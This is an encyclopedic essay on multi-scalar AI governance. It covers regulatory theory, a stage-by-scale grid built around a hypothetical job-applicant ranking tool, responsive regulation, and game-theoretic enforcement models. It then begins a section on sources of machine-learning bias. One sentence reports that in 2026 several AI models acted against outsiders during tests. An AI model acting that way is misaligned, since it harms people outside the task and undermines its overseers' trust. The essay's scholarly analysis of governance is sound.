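# Multi-scalar AI governance: regulating practitioners, communities, companies and regulators at every stage of development

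## What it means to govern AI at several scales and stages

Multi-scalar AI governance is the view that societies should govern artificial intelligence (AI) at several levels and at every stage of a system's existence, from the decision to build it to its shutdown. Its defenders want measures that act on the engineers and managers who build a system, the communities around them, companies and industry bodies, and legislators and regulators themselves. They think societies govern AI badly when their rules act at only one point, for example through a national law on finished products.

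Multi-scalar AI governance has no founding text or school of that name. The thesis draws on regulatory scholarship, software engineering and AI ethics, where writers more often speak of "multilevel", "layered" or "life-cycle" governance. Recent reviews tend to support governing AI by stage. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that the academic literature converges on governance that differs from one stage to the next, and that it treats governance more as a process than as a property of a product. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) calls for legal requirements that match the points where developers make decisions. Practitioners in the studies it covers often found AI rules too abstract or too ambitious to apply.

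### Regulation in the narrow and the broad sense

To many people, regulation means that a state issues legal rules and punishes whoever breaks them, which lawyers call command and control. The legal scholar Julia Black warns that its critics often attack a caricature of it. In *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (2002), she found three definitions of regulation in the main textbooks. The narrowest covers government rules and some way to monitor and enforce them, usually a specialist agency. A wider one includes any direct state intervention in the economy. The widest includes every mechanism of social control, from any source, intended or not.

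That last definition includes regulation by bodies other than the state, but it is too broad, since almost anything influences behaviour. Black therefore proposed an intermediate definition, which limits regulation to a "sustained and focused attempt" to change how others act, guided by a defined standard or purpose and meant to bring about a result that the regulator has identified at least in broad terms. It may involve setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour. Under this definition, a trade association can regulate, and so can an insurer that refuses to cover employers who never audit their software. A labour shortage that pushes the same employers to relax their hiring criteria is not regulation, because it is not a deliberate attempt to change their behaviour. The attempt does not have to succeed, so a regulator whose rules everyone ignores is still regulating.

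The Australian scholar John Braithwaite, who wrote the handbook chapter *Regulation* (2003) with Christine Parker, also uses the word "regulation" broadly. In *Regulatory Capitalism* (2008), he divides the work of states into providing, distributing and regulating, and describes regulation as the part of governance concerned with "steering the flow of events". Bodies outside the state also steer events, and Braithwaite holds that regulation by these bodies has grown even faster than state regulation since 1980. Some of them regulate governments. In an example Black takes from Braithwaite's earlier work with Peter Drahos, credit-rating agencies do so when they grade government bonds, because they have power over governments despite having no legal authority.

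Regulation in this broad sense is a sustained attempt by a public or private body to steer behaviour, with or without the law. Governance is wider still. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, includes in it voluntary standards, industry norms, the habits of design teams and even individuals' practices. The choice of definition matters because a code of conduct among engineers is an alternative to regulation in the narrow sense but a kind of regulation in the broad sense, which lets one ask how well it works and how it affects the other kinds.

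### Scales and stages

In AI governance, a scale is the size of the unit that a measure acts on. The smallest unit is a person. A practitioner is anyone whose work shapes an AI system, such as an engineer, data scientist, designer, tester or product manager. Communities include professional communities held together by shared work and norms, such as a research field, a conference or an open-source project, and affected communities, made up of people who bear the effects of a system they did not build. Companies and industries are larger still, and states and groups of states are the largest.

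The scale of a measure depends on whom it governs, which may differ from who adopts it. For example, a statute can govern a software company by requiring it to test its products, or govern the state by requiring a regulator to publish its inspection results.

Environmental researchers use these terms more strictly. *Scale and Cross-Scale Dynamics* (Cash et al., 2006) defines a scale as any dimension along which a phenomenon can be measured, such as space, time or jurisdiction, and levels as the positions on it. A town and a country are then two levels of one scale. In AI governance, person, community, company and state would be levels of one scale, and the life of an AI system would be a second scale. This distinction separates problems between levels, such as a company's sales targets undercutting an engineer's professional code, from problems between scales, such as a regulator with power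 over companies stepping in only after release when the fault dates from data collection. Writers on AI rarely keep to this distinction and use "scale", "level" and "layer" more or less interchangeably.

A life-cycle stage is a step in a system's existence. The most widely used official model comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. In 2019, its expert group set out four phases: design, data and model-building; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. The phases often repeat, and an operator may decide to retire a system at any point while it is running. For governance, it helps to divide the life cycle further into problem choice, data, training, evaluation, release, use and monitoring, and retirement, because different people tend to be in charge of each.

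Governance work is spread unevenly across these steps. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) maps an organisation's governance tasks onto the four OECD phases. The mapping shows that design is critical and that the tasks that settle who is accountable are concentrated in the early phases. Towards the end the work becomes continuous, because someone has to monitor the system for as long as it runs.

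### A grid, and a tool that ranks job applicants

Scales and stages together form a grid, as a hypothetical case illustrates. A software company sells a tool that ranks job applications. Under AI law, the company is the provider, the organization that develops a system and puts it on the market. A supermarket chain buys the tool and is the deployer, the organization that uses the system in its own work. The provider trains the tool on ten years of the chain's hiring files and treats everyone the recruiters hired as a success, so the tool learns to predict whom those recruiters would have picked. About 300 people apply for each vacancy. The tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top twenty applications.

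The grid below gives some measures that people might take over this tool. Each stands in the column of those on whom it acts.

| Stage | Practitioners | Communities | Companies and industry | Legislators and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Product manager must justify past hiring as the target | Jobseekers' group learns about the plan and comments | | Legislators must review which uses to forbid |
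| Data | Data scientist records whom the files leave out | | Provider must refuse files that lack such a record | |
| Training | Engineer checks whether postcodes stand in for ethnicity | | | |
| Evaluation | | Researchers agree on a shared test for hiring tools | Provider has a separate team repeat the tests | |
| Release | | | Outside auditor certifies the tool | Regulator must employ staff who can read an audit |
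| Use and monitoring | | Rejected applicants get help to pool complaints | Employer compares interview rates between groups every quarter | Regulator must publish its inspection results |
| Retirement | | | Provider deletes the files and warns employers | |

A law that only set conditions for finished hiring tools would fill a single cell, the one for companies at release. The empty cells are not a defect in themselves, and nobody argues that all 28 need a rule. But the grid shows how much one measure may depend on another. The auditor who certifies the tool at release may find that it gives low marks to applicants over fifty. It is hard to tell whether the hiring files or the training caused this without the record that the data scientist made months earlier. If no one made that record, the auditor can report the problem but not locate its source. Multi-scalar governance therefore involves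 both having rules in many cells and trying to make them work together.

### Three neighbouring ideas

Multi-scalar governance is often mentioned alongside multilevel government, multi-stakeholder consultation and polycentric governance. The four concepts overlap a good deal in practice, but they are distinct, and one can construct a case for each that fits only that concept.

Multilevel government divides public authority among tiers. For example, a national ministry might write one rule for finished hiring software and have provincial inspectors enforce it. Two tiers would share the work, but the rule would apply only to companies, and only when they release the software.

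Consultation, even when sincere, brings more voices to a decision but doesn't change how many decisions are made or the points at which they take effect. A single ministry with no provinces beneath it might invite software firms, jobseekers and researchers to comment on the same draft rule, then decide alone. In its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), which Schiff quotes, the White House similarly asked developers of individual products to consult "diverse communities, stakeholders, and domain experts". Schiff also records the worry about "participation-washing", where an organisation consults for show.

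In polycentric governance, a concept developed by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, several decision-making bodies have overlapping responsibilities and no final authority above them. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes AI governance today as polycentric, with cities, states, standards bodies, companies and international organisations all making rules at once. But a polycentric order can also act at only one scale and one stage. For example, three rival certifiers might each inspect finished hiring tools by its own standard, with nobody able to overrule them, and all three would be acting on companies at release.

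For the opposite case, imagine a small country where one labour ministry licenses the engineers who build hiring tools, makes providers keep records of their data, and requires employers to report who gets interviews. The ministry designs the three duties so that each supplies evidence for the next. It consults nobody and no other body has a say, so this is multi-scalar governance without tiers, consultation or rival centres. Few defenders of the thesis would want such a system, since most also favour participation and some dispersal of power, but those commitments need separate arguments.

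### Earlier layered schemes

Several authors had already sorted AI governance into layers. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice*, made fifteen recommendations at three levels. Teams should follow sound software engineering practices, organisations should build a safety culture through management, and industries should submit to independent oversight. He placed government regulation at the industry level, with external auditors and insurers, rather than at a level of its own.

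*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), by Qinghua Lu and colleagues, keeps the team, organisation and industry levels and lists reusable solutions, which software engineers call patterns, for each. A second group of patterns covers the development process. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022) comes closest to the grid above. It splits the industry level into international and national parts, and calls for governance mechanisms linked to both the people involved and the steps of development, so that practitioners can adopt them easily and others can trace who was accountable for what. Its levels are meant for governments, organisations and development teams, and none is for the rejected applicant.

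*A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* (Choung, David and Seberger, 2023) includes citizens alongside governments and corporations, and treats the three groups as interdependent. Trust connects them, and the chapter divides it into competence, integrity and benevolence. Most of the burden falls on corporations, which face pressure from government policy above and public demand below. This simple framework leaves out the stages of development. Individual engineers appear only late, when the chapter recommends training developers in virtue ethics, which focuses on character and judgement more than on rules.

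These schemes are compatible ways of dividing up AI governance for different readers. Shneiderman and Lu write for people who build software, while Choung and colleagues are interested in why the public would trust it.

### Who governs, what, when and how

*Responsible AI Governance* (Batool, Zowghi and Bano, 2024) reviews 61 English-language articles on AI governance from 2013 to 2023, 19 of them empirical. For each article, it examines who governs, what they govern (people, data, processes or systems), when in development they do it, and which frameworks, models, tools or principles they use.

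Five of the 61 articles answered all four questions. Eleven named someone who should be responsible, and nine named a stage. Eleven covered data, nine covered AI systems and only one covered development processes. None treated the people who do the technical work as something to govern. Twenty proposed a mechanism for governance, and a quarter of those answered all four questions. That proportion is a fairer measure than five of 61, because an article that proposes no mechanism can hardly be expected to say who should run it.

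The five complete answers still have gaps. One assigns responsibility to "multiple parties" without saying which, and none covers all four stages that the review distinguishes (initial planning and data collection, then design, development and deployment). Two other articles cover every stage, one with a framework for financial services and the other with an extension of an existing ethics tool, but neither says who is responsible. So none of the 61 articles does both.

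The gaps also vary with scale. Batool and colleagues sorted the proposals into team, organisation, industry, national and international levels. Four of the 19 organisation-level proposals were complete, but none of the eight national or two international ones were.

The review covers academic literature up to 2023, in which calls for governance at every level and stage were easier to find than proposals specifying who should do what and when. It excluded book chapters and reports and left company frameworks for later work, so it cannot show that firms and regulators are equally vague. Batool and colleagues also produced a version covering 28 articles, whose counts should not be mixed with this review's.

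### The argument in five premises

Each step of the following argument for multi-scalar governance has advocates, though no single author states the argument in this form.

1. Harm arises at many stages of an AI system's life.
2. Knowledge of that harm, and control over it, lie with many different people.
3. State rules alone cannot reach all those people and stages.
4. Private governance alone lacks force and legitimacy.
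5. Measures at different scales can reinforce one another.

From these its defenders conclude that governance should act at several scales and stages, with some deliberate fit between the measures.

Harm from the hiring tool could arise at different stages. The provider may choose a poor target by defining a good applicant as one past recruiters liked. The files may contain few women in management jobs. Even a well-made tool can do damage if recruiters stop reading after the twentieth name. To support the argument, the premise must also include the claim that a single inspection at release would miss some of these harms or catch them too late to fix easily. Someone who thinks a thorough final test catches everything can agree that faults arise throughout the life cycle and still want only one checkpoint.

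The argument about knowledge and control draws on theories of decentred regulation, which hold that regulation takes place in many bodies across society. Black writes that "no single actor has all the knowledge required" to solve complex and changing problems. The data scientist knows what the files leave out, the recruiter knows how people really use the ranking, and the provider can change the model but cannot make the supermarket read further down the list. If this is right, a legislature that writes rules for all of them has only part of the knowledge it needs, and its inspectors see only part of what happens afterwards. This is the basis for the third premise, that state rules are insufficient, though not necessarily useless.

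The fourth premise applies the same doubt to industry. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) quotes Braithwaite's remark that self-regulation has "a formidable history of industry abuse", and cites the environmental regulation scholars Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair for the view that voluntary schemes generally work only in combination with command and control. Choung and colleagues observe that technology companies write their own ethical guidelines but hesitate to accept a binding legal framework. Self-regulation raises separate problems of force and legitimacy. A company's ethics board may lack the power to stop a launch, and even a board with that power has no mandate from the people the tool ranks.

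Gunningham and Sinclair's point also supports the fifth premise, since they describe two kinds of measure that work better together than the voluntary kind does alone. Choung and colleagues make a similar claim about companies under pressure from both government and the public.

The argument depends heavily on this last step. The first two premises concern where measures would have to act, and the next two rule out leaving everything to the law or everything to industry. But even if each fails alone, the two may not succeed together. An employer who has passed a voluntary audit may treat it as a reason to ignore the inspector, and an engineer with six sets of rules to follow may follow none of them well. A critic can therefore accept the first four premises and reject the conclusion. Measures at different scales can reinforce one another, but defenders of the argument also need to explain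 when they do.

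## Why regulatory scholars look beyond the state

Before the debate about AI, scholars of regulation had concluded that state rules alone cannot reach everyone who matters. They came to this view in the 1980s and 1990s, often after following inspectors around mines, factories and nursing homes. They found companies that obeyed rules nobody enforced, and agencies that had severe legal powers but almost never used them. Neither finding fits a model in which the state commands and businesses obey out of fear.

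Black (2001), in *Decentring Regulation*, sorts the common criticisms of command-and-control regulation into four kinds. Laws backed by sanctions may be too crude for the problem (instrument failure). The government may know too little to find the cause, design a remedy or detect who is breaking the rule (information failure). Officials may apply the rule badly (implementation failure), and the people it binds may not much want to comply (motivation failure). A law against biased hiring software could fail in all four ways. It might offer no penalty between a warning and a ban. Its drafters might not know that postcodes can stand in for ethnicity, its inspectors might be unable to read a test report, and a supermarket using the software might care more about saving its recruiters' time than about who gets an interview.

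A government could respond to these failures by adding penalties, hiring statisticians and inspecting more often, so they do not yet show that anyone besides the state has to regulate. But the literature on decentred regulation offers several reasons why even a well-equipped state falls short.

### Decentred regulation

Black assembles the decentred account from many writers and warns that probably none of them accepts all of it. The account begins with the complexity of social problems, which have many interacting causes. Some of these causes are unknown, and the mix changes over time.

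Knowledge of those causes is fragmented. Economists have long pointed out that a company knows more about its business than the government does. Demanding the company's information would not fully solve this, because the company does not have all of it either. Some of the writers Black draws on add that each organisation sees the world through its own categories. A provider sees an error rate where its lawyer sees a liability, and combining their reports would not produce a neutral picture.

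Power is also scattered among companies, professions and associations, whose own rules can affect daily conduct as much as the law does. These groups have what Black calls autonomy, meaning that they keep developing in their own way and respond to a rule in ways the rule-makers did not plan. For example, an employer legally required to read fifty applications instead of twenty may spend less time on each. Government and those it regulates also depend on each other, since each has problems the other can help solve. An inspector needs the data scientist's records, and the data scientist may need the inspector's authority to make the company keep them.

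Black draws two further points from this. The line between public and private regulation blurs, because many arrangements in practice combine officials with companies or associations. Writers on decentred regulation therefore recommend hybrid strategies that use several instruments at once and influence behaviour indirectly, by changing how organisations deal with one another.

The legal theorist Gunther Teubner takes the idea of autonomy furthest, treating law, politics and the economy as closed systems that cannot act directly on one another. Under his "regulatory trilemma", a legal intervention ends in one of three ways: business ignores it, it destroys the business, or it destroys the law. Taken literally, this means that a fine could never make a factory comply, but there is good evidence (discussed below) that fines do.

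The milder version supports the premise. If knowledge and power are as scattered as Black describes, even a rich and competent state will miss things when it acts alone. But everyone else, including trade associations and auditors, also has partial knowledge and limited power, so they would not necessarily regulate well. Black has pointed to a more modest benefit, that the decentred view helps people spot regulation in unsuspected places and consider more combinations of state, market and community.

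### Who else regulates, and how

Several related theories are more specific about who the other regulators are and what to do with them. Scott Burris, Peter Drahos and Clifford Shearing set out nodal governance in 2005. A node is any place where people bring together knowledge, capacity and resources to steer events, such as a ministry, a company or a residents' committee. They describe each node by its way of thinking, methods of influence, resources and internal structure. Researchers can use this to map the scattered power that Black describes and to see who has none. In the hiring case, the provider, the supermarket and the labour ministry are nodes, but the rejected applicants have never met and would have to form one before they could influence anything.

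In *Smart Regulation* (1998), a book about environmental policy, Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky recommend combining several instruments and several kinds of regulator: the government, businesses themselves, and third parties such as banks, insurers and campaign groups. When one regulator can't put any more pressure on a polluter, another may be able to, as when a ministry cannot prosecute but a bank is willing to refuse a loan. Gunningham and Grabosky also warn that some instruments work badly together, which matters to anyone adding measures at every scale.

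Elinor Ostrom's work on polycentric governance is evidence that people can regulate themselves. She and her colleagues compared large and small police departments in American cities, and she later studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users made and enforced their own rules. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small, and a government that respected the users' right to organise. Most of the users shared a resource and expected to deal with one another for years. A company whose software ranks strangers has no such relationship with them, so the findings apply more easily to professional communities than to markets.

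Meta-regulation is state oversight of how organisations regulate themselves. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes an early form, enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, a public agency ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the company does not. The supermarket might write a rule on how far down the ranking its recruiters must read, and the labour ministry could then punish it for ignoring that rule. Unlike a voluntary code, these rules have legal force, and they still draw on the company's own knowledge. The weak point is ratification, because the agency has to judge rules written by companies that know more than it does.

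Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal (2017) model regulation as a relationship between a regulator, a target, and a regulatory intermediary, such as an auditor or certifier, that helps the regulator influence the target. The intermediary may bring expertise, access or credibility that the regulator lacks, but the regulator comes to depend on it. An auditor paid by an AI provider, for example, has a reason to go easy on the provider's tool. Other theories mention such third parties, but the three-party model makes it easier to ask which link in a chain of regulation failed.

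In nodal and polycentric accounts, the state is one centre of governance among many. Meta-regulation depends on the state as an overseer. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that self-regulation works best when backed by a state that can put a company out of business.

### The regulatory pyramid

Responsive regulation grew out of a disagreement between people who thought companies comply only under threat and those who thought persuasion works better. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in pharmaceutical companies, coal mines and nursing homes, and found that both sides were partly right. One drug company kept fairly high standards in a country with effectively no drug regulation. Nursing home managers often agreed to costly improvements even when they knew refusing carried no legal risk. Other managers cut whatever they could, and many individuals did both at different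 times.

A regulator who only persuades will be exploited by people who are after money. One who mainly punishes will offend people who already meant to comply and will, as Ayres and Braithwaite put it, spend more time in court than in mines. Punitive inspectors also learn less, whereas mine safety directors and heads of nursing would take a friendly inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and show where the files were.

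Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is to start with persuasion and get tougher only when it fails. Their example of an enforcement pyramid has six layers, from the bottom up:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. temporary suspension of the licence
6. permanent loss of the licence

The width of each layer of the pyramid shows its share of enforcement activity, so most cases should end at the bottom. The regulator moves up a layer when a company refuses to cooperate and moves back down when the company reforms. A second pyramid applies to whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and rises through enforced self-regulation to command regulation, first with punishment at the regulator's discretion and then with automatic punishment. An industry association that fears the upper layers has a reason to discipline its own members.

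Friendly advice at the base of the pyramid works because a company can see the heavier sanctions that will follow if it ignores the advice. The company must believe that the regulator would escalate, so one drastic sanction is not enough. Some agencies can do little except revoke a licence. That threat does not deter minor breaches by a television station, because the owners know that no government will take the station off the air over one. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to drunk driving, where many police officers decline to make an arrest if prison is mandatory. Graduated sanctions give the regulator a believable response to every level of misconduct. They also remove the gain from stalling, since penalties rise as a company drags out negotiations.

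The threat of punishment works best in the background. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer called Smith, who thinks of cheating, briefly pictures trouble with the tax office, and then remembers that he is an honest man. He never calculates the odds of being caught. If an auditor later treats an honest mistake as fraud, Smith starts thinking about how to win instead of what he owes. Psychological experiments on children and students similarly suggest that heavy rewards and punishments tend to weaken people's own reasons for behaving well.

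For companies that respond to neither conscience nor fear, the pyramid ends in incapacitation, which means taking away their ability to do harm, for instance by revoking their licence. *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward* (Kolieb, 2015) later reworked the pyramid as a "regulatory diamond" to include rewards.

Ayres and Braithwaite predict that agencies with the most severe powers will use them least. Grabosky and Braithwaite's 1986 study of 96 Australian regulators found a group of agencies, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. Companies may have complied because the agencies had these powers, or the agencies may have been too close to their industries to act.

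### The enforcement game

The political scientist John Scholz had already given a mathematical reason for mixing persuasion and punishment. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) treats enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other. The company can comply or evade. The regulator can be flexible, overlooking trivial breaches in return for real effort, or enforce every rule to the letter.

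With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the game looks like this. The company's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they meet only once, the company does better by evading, whether the regulator is strict (1 against 0) or not (5 against 3). The regulator likewise does better by being strict, whether or not the company evades, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3.

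Repetition changes this. Suppose the regulator plays tit-for-tat: it is flexible in the first round, and in each later round it answers the company's previous move, with strictness for evasion and flexibility for compliance. Let *w* be the company's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round. A company that always complies earns

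3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

A company that always evades earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Compliance is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which gives *w* ≥ 1/2.

A cleverer company might alternate. It evades while the regulator is flexible (5), complies while the regulator punishes it (0), and evades again once it has won forgiveness. That earns 5 + 5*w*² + 5*w*⁴ + … = 5/(1 − *w*²). Compliance is at least as good when

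3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, which gives *w* ≥ 2/3.

So tit-for-tat deters constant evasion once the discount factor reaches 1/2, but alternating evasion only once it reaches 2/3. Robert Axelrod, whose work Scholz built on, proved that if neither form of evasion beats steady compliance against tit-for-tat, no other strategy does. A company that has already lapsed also does best by returning to compliance when the discount factor is above 2/3. In general, the two thresholds are (*t* − *r*)/(*t* − *p*) and (*t* − *r*)/(*r* − *s*), where *t* is the company's payoff for exploiting a flexible regulator, *r* for mutual cooperation, *p* for mutual hostility and *s* for complying under a strict regulator.

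Scholz illustrated the game with two pollution cases from California. In one district, a company and the agency agreed on a change to the production process, which he estimated cut pollution by 100 tons a year for about $2 million. In another, a legal battle over a similar rule led to a cut of at most 75 tons, probably for more than $3 million. Adding hypothetical figures for the other two outcomes, he found that the company should cooperate if its discount factor exceeded 0.5. Ordinary borrowing costs implied a factor of about 0.8. On these assumptions, a company that expects to deal with the regulator again has reason to cooperate even if it feels no duty to.

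### Rare inspections and irreversible harm

That expectation is fragile. Scholz's discount factor combines the ordinary preference for money now with the company's estimate of the chance of another round. If the company expects no other round, the factor is zero.

Suppose a company's discount factor is 0.8 per year and each round lasts from one inspection to the next. Annual inspections keep the factor above both thresholds. If inspections happen every two years, the factor falls to 0.64, so constant evasion is still less profitable than compliance, but alternating between the two is more profitable. If they happen every four years, the factor falls to about 0.41, and even constant evasion is more profitable than compliance. A start-up whose founders hope to sell it within months may care little about even an annual inspection.

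Scholz also assumes that each side learns what the other did by the end of the round. Suppose instead that the regulator notices evasion only with probability *q*. After the first round, a firm that always evades earns 1 when the regulator noticed its previous breach and 5 when it did not, an average of 5 − 4*q*. Deterring it then requires *qw* ≥ 1/2, where *w* is the discount factor. If *w* is 0.8, the regulator would have to catch at least five breaches in eight. That would be hard with a hiring tool whose bias shows up only when someone compares thousands of results.

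Tit-for-tat has a different problem when a single release can do great harm, because it always punishes evasion one round late. A regulator can order the supermarket to review applicants whom a hiring tool misranked, but punishing a company in the next round does not undo the damage if its system has helped attackers to shut down hospitals. The gains from evasion may also be too large for later punishment to deter it. If the payoff for one act of evasion rises from 5 to 20 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold for constant evasion rises to 17/19, or about 0.89, and a company with a factor of 0.8 will evade.

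Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails when a company that cares only about profit meets the regulator just once, but they say that punishing everyone from the start costs too much except for the most serious offences. They recommend incapacitation for offences too lucrative to deter. Several of the powerful agencies in the Australian study could apply it in advance, since drug and vehicle safety regulators can keep a product off the market. Requiring a permit before sale works even on a company with no concern for the future. Checks on data and training would also give a regulator several rounds with an AI provider before release, but a provider that knows which check comes last has no later round to fear. The decision to release a dangerous system therefore cannot rest on tit-for-tat, even if the regulator covers many earlier stages.

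### Evidence from workplaces and factories

Scholz later tested his theory on workplace safety, in a 1991 study that Ayres and Braithwaite report. He compared how well the federal safety agency's enforcement prevented injuries in 34 American states. Enforcement was more effective in states that cooperated with most companies and were firm with the "bad apples", as the theory predicts. A comparison between states is weaker evidence than an experiment, since states that enforce this way may differ in other respects.

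Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a single fine against one industrial plant made the regulator more credible with every plant in its jurisdiction. The other plants responded nearly as strongly as the one fined. In Scholz's game each company learns only from its own history, but real companies also watch what happens to their neighbours, so one visible penalty can replace many inspections, which helps a regulator who inspects rarely. The finding supports the upper layers of the pyramid better than the base, because it concerns fines and does not show whether persuasion would have worked as well.

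There is much less evidence on how many companies would comply without a threat. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20 per cent would, 5 per cent would always try to cheat, and the other 75 per cent would comply if they saw the cheats punished. Ayres and Braithwaite repeat these figures, as does Scholz, but the figures are one administrator's impression. *Building Better Compliance*, a response to an empirical study of corporate crime, finds the same weakness across the field. The United States collects no routine data on whether companies obey the law, and the paper concludes that enforcement practice still rests too much on "aphorisms and hunches".

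### Capture and the third player

Capture happens when an industry wins over the agency that should control it. This is awkward for responsive regulation because the conditions that build trust also make capture easier. In the study of 96 Australian regulators, agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Each result could reflect healthy cooperation or capture. The usual safeguards, rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, also make cooperation harder.

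Ayres and Braithwaite use the enforcement game to separate three forms of capture. Inefficient capture replaces mutual cooperation with evasion that the regulator tolerates, which lowers the joint total from 6 to 5 with the payoffs above. Zero-sum capture replaces mutual hostility with tolerated evasion, so the company gains and the public loses. Efficient capture replaces mutual hostility with mutual cooperation, because the regulator has come to care about the needless costs it was imposing. Everyone is better off, and most people would call the regulator reasonable.

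Whether each form appears depends on the weight *a* that the regulator gives to the company's payoff, with the remaining 1 − *a* given to its own. Tolerating evasion is worth 5*a* to the regulator, which is more than the 1 it gets from a hostile stand-off when *a* is above 1/5. Harassing a compliant company is worth 5(1 − *a*), which is less than the 3 it gets from cooperation when *a* is above 2/5. With these payoffs, a regulator who grows more sympathetic to industry starts to tolerate evasion before losing the temptation to harass compliant companies, though other payoffs can reverse the order.

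Their remedy is tripartism, which makes a public interest group the third player. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. A company that wanted to evade the rules safely would then have to win over the group too, and rival groups would be ready to expose and replace any group that sold out. Most Australian states had moved towards this in workplace safety, where elected union representatives could accompany the inspector and attend the meeting afterwards. For the hiring tool, a jobseekers' organisation might see the test results, join the talks with the provider, and go to court if the ministry did nothing. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite argues that without some third party "money power" will capture and corrupt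 regulation.

One worry is that campaigners will prefer a fight to a settlement. Scholz's study of 34 states gives this some support, since enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints, and that workers may complain more because enforcement is failing. They also argue that exclusion makes groups combative. A group that rarely gets a hearing has good reason to take whatever it can win today, while powerful insiders such as the Swedish Trade Union Confederation usually bargain. This is plausible, but Ayres and Braithwaite describe their own case for tripartism as "purely theoretical". They also concede that tripartism fails where the weaker side has no organisation or expertise. Most people turned down by an algorithm are in this position.

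### Accountability, legitimacy and the capable state

Spreading regulation over many bodies can leave nobody answerable for the result. If the hiring tool turns out to reject older applicants, the provider can point to the auditor's certificate, the auditor to the standard, and the supermarket to both. Adding a supervisor for each body doesn't solve this, because someone must then supervise the supervisors. Ayres and Braithwaite want rivals who can replace an unfaithful guardian, but they also insist on safeguards that belong to the state: appeals to independent courts, legal limits on the heaviest sanctions, and elected legislators who can forbid a practice.

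Private rule-makers also lack a mandate from the people their rules affect, even when engineers trust their expertise. *Regulatory Alternatives for AI* (Clarke, 2019) found no meaningful self-regulation of AI by companies, industries or professions, and proposed co-regulation instead. Parliament would set the requirements, sanctions and agencies' powers. An independent body representing all the groups involved, including the affected public, would write the detailed obligations. This body would have more legitimacy than a company's ethics board, though much of that legitimacy would come from parliament.

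Tit-for-tat enforcement requires a state regulator that can tell compliance from evasion, escalate when necessary and win in court. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that the strategy succeeds only where regulators have "embeddedness", the institutional capacity to bring the law and people's moral views into line. An agency without real power can bluff for a while. British water inspectors in the 1980s exaggerated the consequences of prosecution when the fines were trivial, but one determined company with good lawyers could have exposed them.

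Supporters of nodal governance reply that a weak regulator can escalate by enlisting others, such as campaign groups, foreign customers or a stronger agency abroad. Braithwaite takes up this reply in a chapter of *Regulatory Capitalism*. The approach works when those others have some hold over the company. The premise about the limits of state rules therefore holds, with a qualification. The state needs help to reach everyone who matters, but most of its helpers are more effective when the state is strong.

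Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, recommends responsiveness and a wider range of instruments for AI as well. An AI regulator would then need to know early whether a company was cooperating. If the regulator's staff cannot read the hiring tool's test results, they cannot tell an honest provider from an evasive one and have no basis for deciding whether to persuade or punish.

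## Where in development harm arises, and who controls each stage

The case for multi-scalar governance starts from the claims that harm arises at many stages of an AI system's life and that knowledge of that harm and control over it are divided. Most of the evidence about which stages harm arises at comes from research on biased systems, but in 2026 several AI models also acted against outsiders during tests.

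### Seven sources of bias

Machine-learning systems find patterns in past examples and apply them to new cases. When such a system treats a group badly, people commonly blame "biased data". *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) argues that this explanation is too vague to help anyone fix the problem. It describes an imaginary engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague tries the same fix on a tool that predicts which job candidates are suitable and rarely picks women. Adding more examples of women doesn't help, because the tool learns from people's ratings of candidates, and the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old ones.

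Suresh and Guttag identified six sources of harm and the stage of development at which each arises. In a 2021 revision of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, they added a seventh.

Historical bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the values that people want a system to carry, and it exists before anyone collects data. In 2018, women ran 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that showed women in 5 per cent of its pictures would be accurate but could still reinforce a stereotype. Better sampling does not help, so someone has to decide what the results should look like. Suresh and Guttag want affected members of society to take part in that decision.

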